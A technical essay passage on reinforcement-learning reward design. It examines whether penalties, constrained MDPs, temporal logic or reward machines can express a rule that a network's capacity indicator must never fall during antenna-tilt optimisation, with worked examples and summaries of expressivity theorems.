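This guarantee also prevents potential-based shaping from imposing a rule on the path. If the dipping route was optimal before shaping, it remains optimal afterwards. Ruling it out would require changing which policies are optimal, and the theorem shows that this kind of shaping cannot do that.

Basing the potential on the rule itself does not help. Suppose the designer adds the monitor's verdict to the learner's state and gives "violated" a potential of −100 and everything else a potential of 0. At γ = 0.9, the shaping term is −90 on the step when capacity first falls. On every later step it is 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10. Discounted to the time of the fall, this infinite series of rewards sums to exactly 90, which cancels the penalty. The same happens if the designer derives the potential from a logical formula.

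Shaping can speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for learners that keep a table of estimated returns for each state and action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial estimates. Given the same experience, a shaped learner and one initialised this way make identical updates, and under the usual methods of choosing actions they pick each action with the same probability. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good. It may steer early exploration towards high-capacity settings, but the learner corrects it with enough experience.

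According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee and can alter the final policy. Roboticists accept that as a risk, but a designer trying to rule out dips in an indicator adds the extra reward in order to change the policy.

### A penalty for each fall

A fixed penalty is not potential-based, because the learner never gets it back, so it can change which policy is optimal. If the best plan that keeps the rule returns 10 and a plan with one fall returns 18, any penalty above 8 makes the first plan better, provided that discounting does not reduce the penalty. The gap is also 8 in the five-level cell at γ = 0.9, where the dipping route returns 37 and the steady route returns 29. The fall comes on the first step of the dipping route, so the penalty is not discounted.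 A penalty of 9 lowers the dipping route's return to 28, which makes the steady route better.

The complete reward is the level the cell reaches, minus a penalty P if that level is lower than the previous one. Like the rule itself, it needs no extra memory. The logical formula stays false once capacity has fallen, but the penalty still gives the learner a reason to avoid another fall.

The designer could instead make the penalty proportional to the size of the fall, at w per level lost. In the five-level cell, the dipping route loses one level, so its penalty would not change. With a continuous indicator, however, a fall of a hundredth of a level would bring a penalty of only w/100, and a learner might accept many such falls in exchange for reward elsewhere. A fixed penalty deters small falls as strongly as large ones, but it also applies in full when measurement noise makes the indicator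 appear to fall.

The designer could instead end the run at the first fall. The dipping route would then return 1 instead of 37, so no penalty would be needed. But this works only when the return from continuing is positive. The reward of Aumayr and colleagues never rises above 0. With all three indicators at 0.5, it adds up to about −5.6 over an endless run at γ = 0.9. Ending the run stops these losses, so a learner with that reward could gain by making capacity fall.

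### How large the penalty has to be

The indicator may fall long after the action that caused it. For example, a change in antenna tilt may do no harm until evening traffic arrives, and then only on some evenings. Discounting reduces the weight of a late penalty, and uncertainty lowers its expected value, so the calculation has to include both the delay and the probability of a fall.

Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and the learner always has some way to continue without capacity ever falling. Suppose also that a "fatal" choice leads to a fall k steps later with probability at least p. A learner that keeps the rule earns at least r_min per step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. A learner that makes the fatal choice earns at most r_max/(1 − γ) before penalties, and on average it loses at least pγᵏP to them. Keeping the rule is certain to be better if

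P > (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ) × γᵏ × p)

With a reward range of 1, γ = 0.9, k = 20 and p = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 8,200. This is the product of a factor of 10 from the length of time over which the fatal choice might bring more reward, 8.2 from the delay, and 100 from the small probability.

This penalty is sufficient but often much larger than necessary. In the five-level cell, where the range is 4 and the fall is immediate and certain, the formula gives 40, although any penalty above 8 would be enough. It is also very sensitive to the discount factor. If γ is 0.5 instead of 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives about 210 million. If γ is 0, as in the work of Aumayr and colleagues, no penalty can deter a choice whose consequences arrive later than the next step.

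Researchers have published similar bounds. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider systems without randomness in which an unsafe state lasts forever and costs C on every step. If violations always follow within H steps of the fatal choice, a sufficient cost is

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 20, C must exceed 7.2 per step, a discounted total of 72 at the moment of the violation. When a fall is certain, the formula for P gives 82. The difference of 10 is the future reward that the learner loses in Thomas and colleagues' setting but would keep in a mobile network, where service continues after a fall.

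*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) covers tasks with randomness and no discounting, which end when the learner reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Its penalty is the reward range times D/C, where D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. As before, a length of time is divided by a probability. In the paper's smallest example, every move gives a reward of -1, the goal is two moves away and the unsafe state is one move away. With a penalty of 1, the learner still heads for the unsafe state, but with a penalty above 2 it goes to the goal.

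All of this assumes that the learner can be certain of keeping the rule. An appendix by Thomas and colleagues outlines what changes when even the safer action can fail. Their condition then includes a denominator that is positive only if the risky action's chance of failing, discounted for the delay, exceeds the safer action's chance. Otherwise, a larger penalty can push the learner towards the risky action. Suppose the safer action lowers capacity immediately with probability 1%, while the risky one lowers it 20 steps later with probability 5%. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted penalty is 0.01P for the safer action and about 0.006P for the risky one. Raising P therefore strengthens the learner's preference for the risky action, even though it is five times as likely to break the rule.

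### When a finite penalty is enough

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show what a penalty can guarantee in the simplest case. They assume that the state and action determine the next state, that rewards are bounded, and that the designer has marked some states as failures. A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure from there forever. From any other state, failure is inevitable, and they assume it happens within a fixed time, T_f.

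Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold above which any penalty makes every optimal policy that starts in a viable state avoid failure forever. Each of these policies also earns as much of the original reward as any policy that never fails, so in theory the penalty cannot be too large. The proof compares the value of viable and non-viable states. A policy that stays in viable states never incurs the penalty, so the penalty does not affect what it earns. Every path that leaves the viable states ends in failure, so leaving is never worthwhile once the penalty is large enough.

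For the capacity rule, the failure state is the monitor's "violated" state, and a state is viable if the learner can start there and keep capacity from ever falling. Massiani and colleagues let a run stop at failure, but note that the result extends to systems that continue afterwards if the penalty is larger. The gap of 8 in the five-level cell is an example, since it comes entirely from reward collected after capacity falls.

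The threshold is proportional to (1/γ)^T_f, so it can be enormous for a learner that discounts heavily. It also depends on the rest of the reward, as Massiani and colleagues show with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the reward is 1 at the desired orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. If the reward is 1 whenever the satellite is near the right height, whatever its speed, the satellite can collect reward while it is already bound to fail, and the penalty has to be 111. If the reward is instead reduced for high speed and thruster use, staying safe loses a lot of reward, and the penalty has to be 136. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest event in a chain that leads to failure, because this shortens the delay.

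Antenna tilt does not fit these assumptions well, because the indicators respond with some randomness. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if there are states from which the learner can avoid failure whatever happens. If there are no such states, as when evening traffic lowers capacity at any tilt, they expect penalties to harm the policy. Their result does not cover rules that allow a small probability of violation, or neural networks, which Ericsson used as its learners. Networks are excluded because they store their estimates for all states in shared parameters, so a large penalty in one region can distort the estimates in another. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for networks.

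### What a large penalty costs in practice

The exact size of the penalty matters because a learner has to estimate its effect from experience, so a designer cannot always choose a huge one. In the example with a penalty of about 8,200, a fall 20 steps away is worth −1,000 after discounting and happens once in 100 tries. The average discounted penalty is therefore 10 per try, just enough to cancel the largest possible gain from the fatal choice. But after 100 tries there is a 37% chance that the learner has not seen a single fall and the fatal choice still looks harmless. Estimating the average with a standard error of 1 takes about 10,000 tries, which include about 100 real falls.

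Experiments confirm that larger penalties slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a learner to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping in lava. On each move, a random action had a 25% chance of replacing the chosen one. They tried penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to policies that ended in the lava more often, but learning took longer to converge when the penalty was large. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robots, where a larger penalty led to substantially fewer violations but slower improvement in reward.

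Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason. They penalise a policy for the amount by which its average cost exceeds a limit, and prove that a finite penalty factor gives the same optimum as the constraint. However, their method estimates a new policy's results from data that the previous policy collected, and their bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to the penalty factor. Other papers describe related difficulties without measuring them. *CSPO* (2026) warns of noisier updates and overly conservative behaviour, and *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) warns of numerical instability. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses a method that applies the whole accumulated cost as a penalty at the step where a run crosses its limit. This creates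 a sudden jump in reward that the learner's estimates have to reproduce.

These drawbacks are not always prohibitive. After Zhang and colleagues rescaled their learner's estimates to a standard range, one fixed factor worked well across different tasks, and the results were stable over a wide range of factors. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed some algorithms designed specifically for constraints.

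A large penalty can also stop the learner from acting. Suppose that changing the tilt of a cell at level 2 moves it permanently to level 3 with probability 90% and to level 1 with probability 10%. At γ = 0.9, leaving the tilt alone returns 20, and changing it returns 28 − 0.1P, where P is the penalty. If P is above 80, the learner leaves the tilt alone. This is correct if the operator means that capacity must never fall, but many operators would accept the 10% risk of a decline.

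In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) observed an extreme form of this in language-model agents that carry out tasks such as system administration and customer service. When they trained agents with penalties but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run. Combining penalties with a reward for success worked much better. On a benchmark of real shell commands, agents trained on success alone committed 3.7 harmful actions per task, and agents with an added penalty committed 0.7. Success rates were low in both groups, at 12% and 10%, a difference within the variation between training runs. The penalised agents had not become passive, since they took about 13 productive actions per task, compared with about 4 for the agents trained on success alone.

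Li and Shi start from nearly the same complaint as Ericsson, that a reward for outcomes cannot express a rule about the path, and they respond by adding a penalty to the reward. The penalty was not reliable even when combined with a reward for success. They also had to reward the action that complies with each rule, show the agents some examples of compliant behaviour, and phase out the extra terms once the agents had learned to comply.

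Ericsson's statement that the capacity rule "would be very hard to include" is therefore wrong if it means that nobody can write the reward. The reward takes one line, and if the learner can always follow the rule, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy follow it. This doesn't settle whether a single reward can express every other requirement. The statement is more defensible if it means that the penalty is hard to set. How large the penalty must be depends on the rest of the reward, the discount factor, and the delay and probability of the falls, which differ from one network to another. Overestimating it to be safe slows learning.

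A designer can partly automate the setting of the penalty. In the method of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the learner sets its own penalty from the highest and lowest returns it has estimated so far, and raises the penalty as those estimates spread apart. Even with automatic adjustment, a learner without a model still discovers which behaviour is penalised only by incurring the penalty, which on a live network means real falls in capacity.

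## What a single reward cannot express

A large enough penalty makes a learner obey the capacity rule wherever some policy can obey it. Yet researchers have proved that no reward can express certain tasks. The two results are compatible because "express" means something different in each.

The proofs test the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. They concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. A penalty for each fall in capacity is a Markov reward, since it depends only on the capacities of two successive states.

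Applied to Ericsson's rule, the argument against rewards has four steps:

1. A requirement such as "capacity must never fall" defines a task.
2. For some tasks, no Markov reward expresses the task.
3. The capacity requirement is one of those tasks.
4. The designer therefore needs something besides a reward.

Step 2 is a theorem, but step 3 does not follow from it. Whether step 3 is true depends on what counts as expressing a task with a reward.

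### The best policy or the whole ranking

In the weaker sense, a task is a policy, and a reward expresses the task if that policy is optimal under it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that such a reward always exists if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the present state. The reward is 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for any other action, so the policy receives a total of 0, the highest possible. Writing this reward requires already knowing the policy, so it is useless in practice.

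The same method works for a set of policies if the designer can describe the set by listing the permitted actions in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that it works for no other sets. The task "always go in the same direction" cannot be described this way, because if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is going north in some places and east in others. A reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

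A single reward can express the monotonicity rule because capacity is part of the state. If at least one policy never lets capacity fall, a reward of −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise makes exactly those policies optimal. This reward is a counterexample to the mathematical version of Ericsson's claim, that no reward makes exactly the rule-abiding policies optimal.

In the stronger sense, a task is a ranking of all policies, and the reward has to reproduce the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate mostly use this sense because learners in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

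A penalty P can make the right policy optimal and still rank other policies incorrectly. In the five-level cell at γ = 0.9, the steady route returns 29, the dipping route returns 37 − P, and leaving the cell idle at level 2 returns 20. Suppose the operator prefers any policy that never risks a fall to any policy that does. A policy that takes the steady route 99% of the time and the dipping route 1% of the time returns 29.08 − 0.01P, so P must exceed 908 to rank it below the idle policy. If the chance of the dipping route is 0.1%, P must exceed 9,008. For any fixed penalty, a policy with a small enough but nonzero chance of taking the dipping route will rank above the idle policy.

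### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways for a designer to define a task:

- **Acceptable policies:** the designer lists the policies that will do.
- **An ordering of policies:** the designer says which policies are better than which, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories:** the designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

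They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One small example, adapted here to an antenna, covers all three. A controller makes one decision in the morning and one in the evening. Each time, it can tilt the antenna down or leave it alone, and its state records only the time of day. The operator wants exactly one downtilt a day.

Let m₁ and m₀ be the rewards for tilting and not tilting in the morning, and e₁ and e₀ the rewards in the evening, with any discount already included. The four possible days earn:

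| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Leave | yes | m₁ + e₀ |
| Leave | Tilt | yes | m₀ + e₁ |
| Tilt | Tilt | no | m₁ + e₁ |
| Leave | Leave | no | m₀ + e₀ |

The two acceptable returns add up to m₁ + m₀ + e₁ + e₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable days therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable days. If a reward makes both acceptable days optimal, all four days have the same return.

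The obstacle is that the evening state doesn't record what the controller did in the morning. If it did, the designer could reward the opposite action. Abel and colleagues choose to hold the states fixed, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that a reward depending on the whole history is hard to learn from. But a temporal-logic rule needs only its monitor's states, not the whole history.

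Some failures are technicalities. In one example from Abel and colleagues, only one policy is acceptable, and no reward can separate it from another policy that differs only in a state neither ever reaches, because the paper compares returns from the starting state. Other failures depend on whether acceptable policies must tie. Suppose the operator accepts a day with no downtilt or one, but not two. A reward of −1 per downtilt ranks the unacceptable day last. But any reward that makes the three acceptable days exactly equal makes the fourth equal to them too.

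### A test for whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The procedure uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum over state-action pairs of the reward for each pair multiplied by its expected discounted number of visits. When the environment is known, these expected visit counts are known too, so the return is a linear function of the unknown rewards.

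For a set of acceptable policies, the program computes the visits for each acceptable policy and for each of its neighbours, the policies outside the set that differ from it in a single state. It then searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every neighbour a return at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. This search is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. If the largest possible ε is 0, no suitable reward exists.

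Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. A series of improvements that starts at an unacceptable policy passes through a neighbour before it enters the acceptable set, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

An antenna designer could rarely run this test because it requires the transition probabilities, which the learner does not have, and a list of the acceptable policies, which can be enormous. With three actions, there are 243 deterministic policies for five states and about 3.5 billion for 20 states.

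Abel and colleagues used the test to measure how common the problem is in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and failures became more common as the policies in a set differed more. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare exceptions, but it gives little evidence about how often real requirements are inexpressible, because random sets are not the sets that operators want.

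They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments although no single reward works in all of them. This matters because Ericsson wants a solution that carries over from one operator to the next. The monotonicity rule, in its weaker meaning, avoids this problem. If there are finitely many networks and some policy can keep the rule in each, the designer can use the largest penalty that any of them requires.

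### Several objectives in one reward

Operators usually care about several quantities, and Skalse and Abate ask when one reward can stand in for several. Suppose there are k rewards, and J₁ to Jₖ are a policy's expected returns under each. The operator ranks policies by some rule that uses only these k numbers. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum does so:

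R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

This is again because expected return is linear in the expected visits. A linear function of those visits that depends on them only through J₁ to Jₖ must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ.

A corollary by Skalse and Abate concerns the instruction to maximise J₂ once J₁ reaches a threshold. Policies that miss the threshold are ranked by J₁ alone, and policies that reach it are ranked by J₂ alone. A weighted sum trades the two quantities at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot reproduce a ranking that depends only on J₁ below the threshold and only on J₂ once it is reached. Skalse and Abate allow exceptions only where the threshold makes no difference, for instance because every policy reaches it.

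They also count as an exception any case where no policy exceeds the threshold, because they assume that no policy then satisfies the constraint. This is wrong when a policy can meet the threshold exactly, which matters for the monotonicity rule. For example, if J₁ is minus the expected number of falls and the threshold is 0, no policy can exceed the threshold, but a policy without falls meets it. Their theorem still rules out a single reward here, because the weight on return would have to be positive to rank two policies that never fall by their returns, but 0 to treat two policies that each fall once as equal despite different returns, as the threshold rule does.

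### A limit that allows some risk

When the limit is above zero, there may not even be a single reward that singles out the best policy. Suppose an operator will accept a violation probability of at most 0.05 and has two policies. Policy A never violates the rule and has a return of 10. Policy B violates it with probability 0.1 and has a return of 20.

Following only B exceeds the limit on violation probability, while following only A gives a lower expected return than the limit allows. If the learner chooses B with probability q before each run and A otherwise, the violation probability is 0.1q and the expected return is 10 + 10q. The limit allows q up to 0.5, so the best choice is q = 0.5, which gives an expected return of 15.

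Now replace the limit with a penalty P for each violation:

| Penalty | A | B | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 150 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

B is best when the penalty is below 100, and A is best when it is above 100. At exactly 100, every mixture ties, including those that break the limit. No penalty makes the half-and-half mixture uniquely best, because its score is always halfway between those of A and B.

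### Constrained MDPs

The usual way to state such a limit directly is a constrained MDP, an MDP with a second signal, the cost, which the designer adds up separately from the reward. The learner has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and d is the limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that a linear program can solve this problem when the model is known, but that no one can rewrite it in general as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. Skalse and Abate also cite a proof by Miura that constraints can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in strictly more cases than a single reward can.

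A learner without a model commonly handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. This is a price per unit of cost that the training program adjusts as it goes. The learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each round the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_c − d))

The penalty weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The step size η controls how fast the weight changes.

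With the two policies above and η = 100, λ starts at 0 and the learner chooses B. B's violation probability is 0.05 above the limit, so λ rises by 5 per round and reaches 100 after 20 rounds. Once λ passes 100, the learner switches to A, whose violation probability is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 5 and the learner returns to B, alternating between the two from then on. Averaged over many rounds, the return is 15 and the violation probability is 0.05, as the operator wanted. But the learner follows B in half of the rounds, and in those rounds subscribers on a live network are exposed to twice the permitted risk.

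Fixing the multiplier λ at its best value, 100, does not help, because all mixtures then score equally and the learner could settle on any of them. Szepesvári argues that the outcome depends on how fast λ is updated relative to the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, updating λ quickly and the policy slowly made the policy settle at the correct mixture, though it oscillated and converged slowly. With the speeds reversed, λ converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. According to Szepesvári, nearly all published methods of this type used the reversed speeds.

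The operator may not want to use the mixture, because, as Szepesvári notes, engineers find it hard to justify random decisions. If the operator insists on a deterministic policy, the best choice in the example is A, with a return of 10. In general, even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. An operator with many similar cells can instead simply run A on half of them and B on the other half.

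Averaging a constraint over runs can also make the best action in one run depend on how well other runs are doing. In a second example of Szepesvári's, runs start in either a left or a right state. Each run that starts on the right adds 1 to the constrained total, each move from left to right subtracts 1, and the average must not be negative. If half of the runs start on the left, all of those may move. If three-quarters start there, only a third of those may move, and if all do, none may. Similarly, an operator's limit on average falls might let one cell's indicator fall repeatedly because its neighbours' indicators never do.

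### Counting falls

A limit of "at most 0.05" on falls can apply to the expected number per run or to the probability that a run contains any fall, and these two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose policy C falls ten times in one of every 100 runs and never in the others, while policy D falls once in eight of every 100 runs. C averages 0.10 falls per run and D averages 0.08, but the probability that a run contains a fall is 1% under C and 8% under D. A 5% limit on the probability would therefore admit only C, while a limit of 0.09 on the expected number would admit only D.

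If the designer gives a penalty of 1 for every fall, the expected total penalty equals the expected number of falls. If the designer penalizes only the first fall, the total instead gives the probability of falling at least once, but the learner's state must then include whether the monitor is in its "violated" state. Each run with a fall adds at least 1 to the number of falls, so this probability never exceeds the expected number, and a limit on the expected number also limits the probability.

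This arithmetic assumes that the cost is not discounted. At γ = 0.9, a fall at step 20 counts as only 0.12 of a fall, so a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost would permit a 41% chance of falling at that step. A designer who wants to limit the chance of falling to 5% should leave the cost undiscounted and fix the length of the run.

If the constraint forbids all falls, the distinction disappears. The expected number of falls is zero exactly when the probability of a fall is zero, with or without discounting. The constraint also rules out mixing in a risky policy, so the designer can delete every action that might lead to a fall and solve the remaining ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic best policy.

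When the limit is zero falls, a Lagrange multiplier λ can rise but never come down, because the measured number of falls can't be below zero. If falls in a cell can be eliminated, λ rises until they stop and then stays constant, so the method automatically finds a large enough penalty. If the sensors are noisy or evening traffic lowers capacity at any tilt, some falls always remain and λ grows without bound.

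### What temporal logic cannot express either

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that their traces satisfy it. LTL and Markov rewards can each produce rankings that the other cannot, so neither is more expressive than the other by this measure.

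LTL's advantage is that a small change in a policy can make the probability of satisfying a rule jump. If a policy causes capacity to fall with probability 0.001 at each step of an endless run, capacity is certain to fall eventually, so the policy satisfies the monotonicity rule with probability 0. Reducing the risk to 0.0001 per step leaves that probability at 0, but eliminating the risk raises it to 1. A discounted reward can't reproduce this jump, because small changes in a policy change its return only slightly. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty P for each fall, the expected discounted penalty is 0.01P at the first level of risk and 0.001P at the second.

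An operator probably would not want the jump. In a trial of 50 steps, one of those policies has a 4.9% chance of a fall and the other has a 0.5% chance. The operator would surely prefer the safer one, but LTL on infinite traces ranks them equal.

LTL's weakness is that a formula is either true or false of a trace. In an environment without randomness, every deterministic policy scores 0 or 1, so no formula can put three of them in strict order. For example, LTL alone cannot rank three cells that stay at levels 4, 3 and 2 from best to worst. A reward can do this easily, which is a good reason for Ericsson's decision to keep the reward and add the logic to it.

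Neither language can state a limit on probability, such as "at most a 5% chance of violation". Subramani and colleagues prove that no objective of this kind can be expressed as the expected value of a score for each run, even if the score depends on the entire run. Extra memory, which helped with the morning and evening tilts, therefore does not help here. The half-and-half mixture shows why. Under any score, its expected score is midway between A's and B's, so it cannot exceed both. A designer who wants such a limit has to state it outside the formula, as in a constrained MDP. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

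### Putting safety first

More recently, researchers have studied exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats Abel and colleagues' result as a limit on one notation for goals, Markov rewards.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify all the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. One condition, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option not reverse an operator's preference between them. A limit on risk violates this condition. The operator in the example prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed half-and-half with A, the first mixture is just A, which returns 10, while the second returns 15 and stays within the limit, so the operator now prefers the mixture containing B.

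Another condition, continuity, requires that for any outcome ranked between a good one and a terrible one, some gamble between those two is equally attractive. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences that violate only this condition. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. They prove that such preferences need a reward with two parts. The learner first compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and compares their expected reward only if those probabilities are equal.

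In the five-level cell, the two-part reward ranks the idle policy above any policy that risks the dipping route, which no penalty could do. Under a condition similar to discounting, it also always has a deterministic best policy, so the learner never needs to randomize. When no policy can avoid falls entirely, the two-part reward still has a solution, whereas a constrained MDP with a limit of zero has none.

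Strict priorities can lead to bad choices. If one tilt has a 10% chance of causing a fall in capacity and returns 30, and another has a 9.9% chance and returns 5, the learner picks the second. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. Most operators would trade off a fall in capacity against other goals.

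### Versions of the monotonicity rule

For a cell with finitely many states and actions, the results sort the possible versions of the rule as follows:

| What the operator asks for | Can one Markov reward express it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy is the highest-earning one that never lets capacity fall | Yes, if some policy can keep the rule | A large enough penalty for each fall |
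| Exactly the policies that never let capacity fall are optimal | Yes, on the same condition | −1 for each fall and no other reward |
| Every policy that never risks a fall ranks above every policy that does | Not in general | A two-part reward |
| The expected number of falls is at most some limit above zero | Not in general | A constrained MDP |
| The probability of any fall is at most 5% | Not in general, even with added memory | A constrained MDP and a monitor |
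| Capacity always stays within δ of its best level so far | Yes, if some policy can manage it | A penalty, and the best level added to the state |
| No action leaves capacity lower than inaction would have | Only for one known network at a time | A model of what inaction would do |

Ericsson's wording matches the first two rows, so a reward can express the rule as the post states it, and step 3 of the argument fails. Step 3 holds for an operator who would tolerate a small risk of the indicator falling, because that looser rule needs a separate constraint.

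The last row is what Skalse and Abate call a modal task, which depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. They prove that an ordinary reward can express any such task in a given environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless what could have happened makes no real difference to the task. The designer would therefore generally need a new reward for each network.

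## Training on a logical rule

A program can derive rewards from a logical formula, so the designer doesn't have to write them by hand. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The program translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the MDP, attaches rewards to the transitions of the combined model, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

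### Pairing the monitor with the network

Operator B's rule allows throughput to be at or below 100 megabits per second for up to five steps in a row, as long as coverage and capacity do not drop during the dip. Its monitor has seven states, which are the counts 0 to 5 and "violated":

- If throughput is high, the count returns to 0.
- If throughput is low, coverage and capacity have held, and the count is below 5, the count goes up by 1.
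- If throughput is low and either coverage or capacity has dropped, or the count is already 5, the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there.

During training, this monitor runs alongside the network. The learner changes the tilt, the network moves to a new state, the labelling function lists the facts that are now true, and the monitor updates its count. The learner then observes the network's state and the monitor's state and bases its next action on both. Each such pair is a state of a new MDP, the product of the original MDP and the monitor. The monitor is deterministic, so all the randomness in the product comes from the network, and training does not require knowing the transition probabilities.

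Suppose the network's state records one of five tilts, five levels of coverage and five levels of capacity, and whether throughput is high. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 250 states, or 1,750 pairs when combined with the seven monitor states. Only 125 × 2 + 125 × 6 = 1,000 of these pairs can occur, because the monitor can only be at 0 or "violated" when throughput is high, and at 1 to 5 or "violated" when it is low. If every run ends at its first violation, one final state can replace all the violated pairs, which reduces the total to 751. The rule therefore triples or quadruples the number of states. A learner that remembered its last five network states instead of using the monitor would have to distinguish 250⁵ combinations, or nearly a trillion.

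The capacity rule costs even less, because the product only has to add whether a fall has occurred.

Because the monitor is a program, the learner can also reuse its experience. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Lasca and colleagues (2026) copy each observed transition once for every monitor state and recompute what the monitor would have done. For example, if throughput stays low from one step to the next, the count might go from 2 to 3. The same transition would have been a violation if the count had started at 5, so the learner gets an example of a missed deadline without missing one. It cannot learn about falls in capacity this way, because it has to observe those in the network.

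### Reward machines

A reward machine is a monitor that also outputs a reward at each transition. It has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, and two functions that take the current internal state and the latest MDP transition. One function gives the next internal state and the other gives the reward. For the throughput rule, the machine could output 0 until it enters "violated" and then output a penalty. This is an ordinary reward in the product MDP, since it depends only on the current pair of MDP state and internal state, the action, and the next pair.

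*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) illustrates the need for memory with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the present move, a car that fills up once and then drives in circles has the same long-run average reward as one that only drives in circles. A reward machine can count the visits with three states (none, one, and more than one). If it gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise, the best policy visits the station exactly once.

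Programs that translate formulas into reward machines usually produce the simplest kind, which gives a reward of 1 in the monitor's accepting states and 0 elsewhere. For runs that end, a state is accepting if the formula is true of the run so far. For runs that never end, the accepting states are ones that a satisfying run visits infinitely often.

Early translations contained errors. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), in 2014 Sadigh and colleagues first proposed LTL as an objective for model-free learners. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues published counterexamples to the 2014 translation and a corrected version that used a different type of automaton.

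### Discounted and average rewards

For the capacity rule, every monitor state except "violated" is accepting, so the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until capacity first falls and 0 from then on. With discounting, this reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose tilt A has a 10% chance of lowering capacity on the first step and never lowers it afterwards, while tilt B has a 1% chance of lowering it at every step. A has a 90% chance of never breaking the rule, whereas B is certain to break it eventually. But at γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for A and 0.99/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.08, for B, so training favours B.

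Raising γ to 0.95 puts A ahead, by 18 to 16.6. But if B's risk is 0.1% per step instead of 1%, B is ahead again, by 19.6 to 18. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem for all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Some published translations work once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the probabilities, which the learner does not have.

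This result is compatible with the earlier finding that a penalty for each fall can make exactly the rule-abiding policies optimal. That finding assumes that some policy is certain to keep the rule. Here such a policy would have a return of 10 at γ = 0.9, more than either A or B. When every policy has some risk of breaking the rule and the learner has to find the one most likely to keep it, discounting can favour the wrong one.

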